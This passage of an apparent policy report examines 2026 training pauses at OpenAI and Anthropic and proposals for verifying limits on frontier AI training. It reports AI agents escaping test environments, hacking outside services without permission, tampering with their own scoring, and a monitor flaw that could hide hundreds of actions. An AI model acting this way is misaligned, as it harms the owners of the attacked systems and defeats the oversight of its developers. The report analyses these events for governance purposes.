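Opponents argue that the controls gave Huawei a protected market and made Chinese leaders willing to spend almost any amount on domestic chips. The Shenzhen machine and China's refusal of H20s both fit that argument. *Two Loops* (2026), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that China's strategy of releasing open models reinforces its industrial dominance. If Chinese factories gain most from models that are good but not the best, keeping China a few months behind the best models may achieve less than Washington hopes.

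China was already spending heavily on chipmaking in 2014, well before the controls, so the controls can't have created its wish for independence, just as the American fuel cutoff didn't create the Argentine junta's. They have probably made the effort larger and more urgent. The controls already leave Chinese developers short of computing power, while independence in lithography is unlikely before about 2030. Until then, China's best alternatives to buying American chips legally are mostly smuggled or rented American chips, which American rules can still make harder to get.

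## AI developers' pauses in 2026

Chinese developers are short of chips because the US government restricts their supply. OpenAI and Anthropic have far more computing power, and both stopped some of their training in 2026, although no government had ordered them to.

The developers paused in response to what their own models had done. In July, OpenAI's agents (models that use tools and work for long periods without step-by-step instructions) broke out of a test environment. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. Anthropic then checked its records and found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered real computer systems without permission.

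Most of the pauses concerned reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and an automatic scorer rewards good results. RL comes after pre-training, in which the model learns from a very large amount of text. Developers call a set of tasks with its scorer an environment. If a model can fool the scorer, it is rewarded for cheating and learns to do it.

### What each pause stopped

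| Pause | What stopped | What continued | How long | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, long-running model | Staff access to the model | Not stated | Not stated | 20 July, after limited access had returned |
| OpenAI, after the Hugging Face attack | RL on the latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Two weeks | 18 August, after it had ended |
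| OpenAI, largest RL run | A run for future versions of its Astra model | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Until 28 August | 18 August, during the hold |
| Anthropic, higher-risk RL | Riskier environments for unreleased models | Other RL | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August | 31 August, after most had resumed |
| OpenAI, September | RL and internal use of frontier models | Apparently, work on less capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | Start on 25 September, end on 23 October |

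The first of these pauses came before OpenAI had announced anything about Hugging Face. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that staff using the model saw failures that OpenAI's tests had missed. The company added new tests and monitoring before giving some staff access again.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the August pause as covering only RL on models the company intended to deploy, and mentions no halt to pre-training. OpenAI had also stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, and then began clearing them one by one. Many jobs involving Astra, its next flagship, were still waiting on 18 August. According to the newsletter thezvi, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were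 showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning that they did things their developers had not intended.

OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that the large training run it had held back was for later versions of Astra. Holding it therefore did not delay the version about to launch, though other precautions did. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August and released GPT-6 Astra six days later. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI trained that model in its largest run so far, on more than 100,000 chips.

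The new precautions failed about three weeks after the restart, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped RL training and internal use of its frontier models. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*, 2026). The newspaper dates the decision to 25 September, but OpenAI's later count of 11 days implies a start around 20 September. OpenAI may have stopped the affected run first and widened the pause afterwards.

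Before resuming training on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its training environment. The agents escaped from isolated machines and reached the live internet, and the company fixed the flaws they had used. It said it found no escape route that agents could easily use while evading its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

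Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes pausing particular environments rather than whole models. The company also stopped outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking skills, and briefly stopped its own. One of its experiments helps explain the focus on environments. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which they knew models could cheat. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own scoring. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. This is a good reason to remove faulty environments, although Anthropic does not claim that they were the only cause of the July incidents.

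### Who could check

The companies themselves decided what to stop, when to restart and what to tell the public. OpenAI announced the two-week pause only after it had ended, so no outsider could have watched it. In October it resumed training but did not say so for 22 days, during which a reader of its public statements would have believed that the pause was still on.

Anthropic's case shows the opposite error, because an outsider comparing the two companies in August would have underestimated how much Anthropic had slowed down. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that in the middle of that month Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report to argue that it did not need to pause its most capable models. Anthropic later said it had paused higher-risk RL for several weeks after the July incidents, so that pause was probably under way at the time.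 The two statements are compatible, because a company can remove some environments and continue to train the model on others.

Press coverage adds little independent confirmation. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), for example, relies on Anthropic's own post. Reporters have been more useful for finding incidents that companies left out. OpenAI did not admit that a swarm of its agents had taken over a German wiki until Reuters reported it (Nolan, 2026). Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks.

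Two outside researchers did get into OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, non-profit organisations that evaluate AI safety, each sent one person between 21 July and 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the conditions:

- OpenAI staff accompanied them, and they used OpenAI's devices, which stayed on the premises.
- They could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff.
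- OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary.
- OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the evaluators could not reveal what it had removed.

Assessors who visited OpenAI found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI was expanding the monitoring system during their visit and later told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards. By late October they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Their visit probably overlapped with the two-week pause, but they were there to assess the monitoring and published nothing that confirms which training runs had stopped.

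The evidence for these pauses is recent, comes almost entirely from the companies, and is mostly unaudited. I still think the pauses happened roughly as described, because too many employees would have known if a company had invented one. Their exact scope is much less certain.

### Did the work move elsewhere?

These halts were pauses by the test of people, money, material and purpose. The companies kept their chips and model weights, and most of the training resumed within weeks. There is no public evidence that either company moved a halted run to a subsidiary, another country or a secret data centre.

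The clearest information about staff dates from spring 2026, before the July incidents, when Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left pre-training or RL to work on safeguards. Each team had to meet set criteria before going back, and most had done so by early summer. The teams were always going to return, so the reassignment was very different from a government dispersing its weapons scientists.

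If the pause displaced any work at OpenAI, that work probably moved into smaller runs. The company continued "smaller-scale training" without publishing an upper limit on its size, and the chips that the large run would have used were free for other research. OpenAI said the smaller runs were for studying model behaviour and testing safeguards. It has not published how much computing each project used, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of these runs also advanced the paused work.

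A company that writes the terms of its own pause can exempt whatever it most wants to continue and end the pause when it likes, so it has little reason to hide anything. The lack of displacement in 2026 is therefore poor evidence of what the same company would do under a long, government-imposed pause.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Its predecessor's good results had evidently not guaranteed good results for the new version. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had called that predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, its "most aligned model to date". In tests designed to tempt a model into attacking the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task, GPT-6 Astra never tried to, while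 the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had tried 56% of the time.

Press reports said that OpenAI would use the shelved model's base model, the version produced by pre-training, for further training. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol soon afterwards. Nothing public suggests that it broke up the team. It seems to have kept the same people, material and purpose, so this would count as displacement if the displacement test were applied mechanically.

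I don't think GPT-6.1 Sol was a case of displacement. OpenAI had decided against releasing one version of one model, and had not promised to stop developing that family of models. The reported fault was in the model's behaviour, which a developer can change through later training, so reusing the base model is a reasonable way to repair it. Releasing a related model is an ordinary product choice. It would be displacement if GPT-6.1 Sol were substantially the shelved model under another name, with the same fault, but there is no public evidence of that. Headlines about a company abandoning a dangerous model described a bigger concession than OpenAI had made.

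### The cost of pausing alone

OpenAI says its security work brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research. Its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A competitor that skipped these precautions could use the time and computing power it saved to get ahead.

Anthropic had once promised to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and would no longer pause on those grounds if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) cites Anthropic's argument that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the world could end up less safe.

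The old pledge was less binding than it sounded, because Anthropic had always kept the right to revise it if rivals made no similar promise. The new policy relies more on public disclosure. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals and promises a risk report every three to six months. Missing a goal would "reflect poorly" on the company, but the goals are "no hard commitments".

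An invented example shows why pausing alone is difficult. Suppose two developers are level, and a long pause would save each of them 4 in expected accident costs. A developer that pauses alone also loses 10 because its rival releases first, so it is 6 worse off. If both pause, neither falls behind and each gains 4. A developer with a large enough lead could pause alone and keep its lead, and Anthropic's policy still allows for a pause in that case.

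Yet both companies did pause without waiting for the other. This fits the example if a short pause loses a company less ground. If two weeks' delay loses it only 3 in position, pausing alone to save 4 is worthwhile. Much of the harm from another attack would also have fallen on the companies themselves, with lawmakers and customers already alarmed. Their behaviour in 2026 is therefore decent evidence that a developer will stop for days or weeks after an embarrassing failure, but it doesn't show that one would stop for a year because of a danger that hasn't yet materialised.

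### Proposals for pausing together

Some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which called for more coordination. On 31 August Anthropic said it wanted a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for such coordination as soon as possible. The mechanism has to be lawful because competitors who agree to hold back products may break competition law.

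On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three steps in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, the industry would coordinate its pace, and countries would cooperate. Others have proposed treaties for the third step. Anthropic committed to the first, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. A company can admit evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and doing so would make coordination easier, because no developer will want to keep to a joint pause if it can't tell whether the others have stopped. Given October's reporting delays, a rival could have stayed paused for three weeks after OpenAI had restarted.

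The METR and Redwood visit suggests that the terms of access will matter a great deal. Companies worry that evaluators will take secrets to competitors, but an evaluator could announce that a training run had stopped or restarted without revealing how the model works. Companies should accept such an announcement more readily than a detailed account of their security flaws.

On 29 September, Donald Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and has no legal force, and none of its reported terms requires a company to slow down. Trump had said days earlier that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China, the Los Angeles Times reported.

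OpenAI's review of its agents' past activity continued after training resumed. By 23 October the company had informed more than 100 organisations about incidents of unauthorised activity. It expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge. The accord's auditors could confirm the next pause while it is happening, but only if the companies let them see the training records and report their findings.

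## Technical studies of whether frontier AI training could be hidden

The auditors in the White House accord would visit companies that admit to training frontier models. An international ban would also have to catch developers who train in secret. No government has yet persuaded a state to give up frontier training, so the evidence consists of engineering estimates and draft treaties. Much of it comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley whose researchers want a worldwide halt. They have a reason to present a ban as enforceable, so the difficulties they concede deserve particular attention.

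### The size of the trace

Engineers measure a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in FLOP. An H100 chip can in theory do about 10^15 operations a second, but it spends much of its time waiting for data. Suppose it manages 4 × 10^14 useful ones. A run of 10^25 FLOP then takes:

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 86,400 seconds a day) ≈ 290,000 chip-days

That is 3,000 chips working for about 96 days. Each chip draws 700 watts, so together they draw 2.1 megawatts, and cooling and other equipment might double that to about 4. The length of the run depends heavily on the assumed chip speed. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) assume simpler arithmetic and about 10^15 useful operations a second per chip, which would cut the run to 39 days.

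The largest AI data centres now draw close to 1,000 megawatts, about 240 times as much as this one. If a site that size held only H100s, it could in principle finish the same run in ten hours.

By current standards, though, a training run of 10^25 operations is small. Belfield estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took twice that. Even if the 100,000 or more chips used to train GPT-6 Astra were no faster than H100s, they would do more than 3 × 10^26 operations in 96 days. A state would find it very hard to hide a run on that scale, but a run of 10^25 operations would fit in an ordinary commercial data centre.

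### How a fixed limit erodes

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses an estimate that the number needed falls by two-thirds each year. The table applies that rate to a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today, using the chip speed and power from the example above.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips needed for 96 days | Power |
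|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 30,000 | 42 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,300 | 5 MW |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 370 | 0.5 MW |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 40 | 0.06 MW |

Under a limit of 10^25, developers could therefore still reach today's 10^26 result after about two years. The price of the same computing power also falls by a factor of about 1.3 a year, so the cost of the result would fall about fifteenfold over those two years.

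The threefold rate is an average, and past progress has been uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven. If a treaty body lowered its limit on a fixed schedule, a similar invention could suddenly put it about two years behind.

How much this erosion matters depends on what governments fear. If they fear that a rival will gain a military lead, monitors can concentrate on the largest sites, because better methods also help whoever has the most chips and the largest developers should stay ahead. But a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen, is dangerous even if someone else has a better model, so monitors would have to watch smaller and smaller sites each year.

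### What monitors could observe

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for data centres. Because so few companies make advanced chips, monitors could record each one as it left the factory and then check that it stayed where its owner said it was. Searching for data centres will become less reliable as developers get better at training one model across several sites.

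Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Remote checks will take longer to set up. Servers in known places could roughly locate a chip by how quickly it responded to their signals, but only if nobody could extract the secret key that identifies it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that adding a protected processor to existing chips would take one to three years, and that replacing them with more secure chips would take two to five.

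Monitors would also need to know what the chips were doing, because the same chips can train a new model or run a finished one. In one method, similar to a financial audit, the owner logs every job, inspectors re-run a sample on computers that both sides trust, and the unexplained chip time must be too small for a banned run. A site with 100,000 chips has 36.5 million chip-days a year, and the 10^25 run in the example needs only 0.8% of them, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of the site's chip time.

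A simpler method is to restrict the cables that connect chips. Chips exchange far more data when training a model than when running one. If inspectors allowed only slow connections between small groups of chips, the owner could still run models for customers but could not train a large model efficiently. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment. They say most of the other methods need years of development, although physical access can often substitute for the missing technology.

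Satellites and electricity records mainly help find sites with 10,000 chips or more. For small clusters, Scher and colleagues rely on sales records, black-market investigations and whistleblowers. The sales records already have a large gap, since the number of chips smuggled to China is probably many times the 3,000 in the example.

### A draft agreement to halt frontier training

Scher and colleagues have written a complete treaty text for a coalition led by the United States and China. Its limits depend on the size of the run:

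- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 to train an existing model further.
- Runs between 10^22 and these limits need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

Several published models already exceed the first limit, including DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can predict how large a run must be to produce a dangerous model, and because better training methods will shrink any safety margin. But a low limit makes violations harder to detect. At the speed assumed above, a run of 10^24 would take 300 chips 96 days and draw less than half a megawatt.

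The draft therefore requires owners to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) at a declared site under permanent monitoring. They would still own the chips and could run existing models on them. The next table uses the faster chip speed that Scher and colleagues assume.

| Cluster size (H100s) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | How hard it is to find | Target date for registering it |
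|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Probably fairly easy | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | May be quite difficult below this size | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Difficult | Year 2 |

For all but the largest clusters, the target date falls at about the time an undeclared cluster could finish a banned run. This timing is sensible, but nobody has tested the targets. They also don't match the treaty text, which gives governments 120 days to locate and consolidate every cluster above the limit. The 3,000-chip site in the example falls between the sizes that Scher and colleagues expect monitors to find and those they are unsure about.

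A more serious weakness is that the United States or China could veto a surprise inspection of its own territory. The draft requires a country to open a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after the treaty's Executive Council has agreed by consensus, and those two countries would be the council's first members. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a suspected state no such veto, though no member has ever used its procedure for surprise inspections. Scher and colleagues expect both powers to rely on their own intelligence services as well. The draft forbids them to obstruct each other's satellites and offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

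### States that stay outside

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, Chinese developers would catch up in about six months. If both stopped, the next country might need a couple of years to catch up. The draft agreement is therefore designed to make staying outside unattractive. Members would normally refuse to sell non-members AI chips or the equipment for making them, while countries that joined could keep their chips and buy more.

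If a state still tried to build a banned system, members could impose sanctions and then, as a last resort, sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The draft allows such attacks only to stop the AI work, not to change a government or take territory. In terms of the earlier bargaining example, that limit could keep the threat of attack from raising the value of the banned system too much. But the government under attack would have to believe that the limit would be respected, and Libya's experience gives it a reason to doubt that.

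### Limits on research

A cap on computing power would quickly lose its effect if researchers could keep improving their methods, so the draft also bans research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It bans work on faster AI chips too, but research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

Research leaves a much smaller trace than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing power for about half the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The draft treaty would leave a cluster that small unmonitored. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually need more chips to find out which of its discoveries were useful.

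Of the 28 possible checks in the paper, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering seem the most effective against secret projects. There are probably at most tens of thousands of relevant experts, and governments could interview many of them. For declared laboratories, the paper favours automated code review. Inspectors could also examine permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest that someone had continued the banned research elsewhere.

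The paper's informal guess is that a legal ban would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, because most scientists and investors obey the law. If, for illustration, methods then improved by a factor of 1.2 a year instead of 3, a hundredfold reduction in the operations needed would take 25 years instead of about four. Even an imperfect research ban could therefore make a computing limit last much longer.

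If AI models learn to do most AI research, a secret project will need chips but few people, so there will be fewer potential whistleblowers to expose it. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, and Western governments still learned its scale only when a director defected.

### Ending an agreement, or leaving it

The MIRI draft has no end date. A member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment before it goes. Other members could still attack its AI projects afterwards.

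Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes much looser terms. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could leave after four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its interests. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. The notice is meant to let members respond if an outsider started to catch up.

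These terms differ because Scher and colleagues worry most about a member that leaves and races ahead, while Finke worries that governments won't join, or will cheat, if they can't leave. Finke's concern fits Spaniel's model, in which a deal lasts partly because each side could still leave. But a short notice period is risky if members keep their chips. At the speed in the first example, 100,000 H100s could complete a 10^26 run within a month of the limits ending. A fixed end date would also encourage companies to prepare for it, as Finke acknowledges, and the agreement would then be closer to a pause than to an end.

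Scher and colleagues accept the same risk while the agreement is in force. They say a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments destroyed existing chips and closed the factories. They chose to keep the chips because running existing models is useful, and because a treaty that took away everyone's chips would be much harder to negotiate.

### Chips in return for safeguards

Belfield's plan relies more on reward. An International AI Agency would certify states that regulated their frontier developers properly, and only those states could import advanced chips. Each chip would have a unique identity in a register, and auditors would check a random sample. Governments could apply the same rule at home by letting a company accumulate large numbers of chips only if it accepted oversight.

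Chips suit this kind of bargain because they become outdated within a few years. As with G42 in Abu Dhabi, a supplier can withhold the next delivery from a customer that breaks its promises. By contrast, a country that has bought a reprocessing plant can use it for decades.

The reward would mean little to a state that can make its own chips, as China is trying to do. It also leaves the buyer with chips that become more useful as methods improve. At the threefold rate, the same chips could achieve nine times as much two years later, even if suppliers had stopped deliveries by then. Belfield says the plan would be much less compelling if better methods or training across separate sites reduced the need for huge data centres. The plan assumes that the largest runs will keep growing, perhaps to 2 × 10^29 FLOP and 5,000 megawatts by 2030, which would be too large for any state to hide or to supply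 with smuggled chips.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed relying on threats. They argue that a government that saw a rival about to gain overwhelming power through AI would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and then, if those failed, by striking data centres. If every major power expects this, none should try to gain such power. They call the result "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Unlike the MIRI draft, their proposal would not need a treaty or inspectors.

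Critics object that threats to attack AI data centres would push projects into hardened or hidden sites, much as Iraq's weapons work expanded in secret after Israel bombed Osirak. Others usually reply that a frontier data centre is too large to hide, and that a project small enough to hide would fall behind. The worked example supports this reply for now, since a site drawing 1,000 megawatts is an easy target and a secret site with 3,000 chips could not match it.

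Erosion weakens the reply each year, at least where the fear is of a particular ability. Suppose, using invented detection rates, that rivals would find a giant site 90% of the time and a small site only 30% of the time. By the earlier bargaining formula, a larger penalty would backfire at the giant site only if it raised the programme's value by more than nine times the increase in the penalty. At the small site, a rise in value of less than half that increase would be enough for the penalty to backfire. A government that feared sabotage would have good reason to choose the small site.

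Sabotage also has to come early, because once a training run has finished, the owner may have copied the weights, and destroying the data centre's chips might not destroy the model. But early in a run, outsiders may not know whether the chips are being used to train a dangerous model or to answer customers' questions. A government relying on sabotage might therefore attack a harmless project, or wait until an attack could no longer help.

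### Compared with plutonium and centrifuges

| | Plutonium | Centrifuges | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main equipment | Reactor and reprocessing plant | About 5,000 basic machines for one bomb a year | About 3,000 H100s for a 10^25 run in 96 days |
| Physical trace | Reactor heat, krypton-85 gas | Very little gas, low power use | Several megawatts of power and heat |
| Could a state make the equipment itself? | Yes, at a basic level | Nearly any state, if Kemp is right | Very few could make advanced chips |
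| Amount that matters | 8 kg | 25 kg of uranium-235 | No agreed figure, and it falls as methods improve |
| Can inspectors account for the product? | Yes, by measuring it | Yes, by measuring it | Not reliably, because copies are easy to make |

AI training is easier to control at the supply stage than centrifuges are, because nobody could copy an H100 in a workshop and TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors used in AI chips. A 3,000-chip site uses a lot of power, but so do many ordinary businesses, so its electricity use alone would not reveal what it was doing.

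The product is much harder to control, partly because it can be copied. An AI inspectorate would also have to keep lowering its limits, and each change would bring smaller sites under inspection. The IAEA, by contrast, can use the same figure for years because the amount of plutonium in a bomb changes little.

Inspectors would also have less time. Monthly checks, the IAEA's target for highly enriched uranium, would probably catch the 96-day run at a declared site with 3,000 chips, but a site with 100,000 could finish the same run in three days. Large declared sites would therefore need inspectors or instruments on site all the time, as the MIRI draft requires. At undeclared sites, inspectors would need a tip from intelligence or a whistleblower before the run ended.
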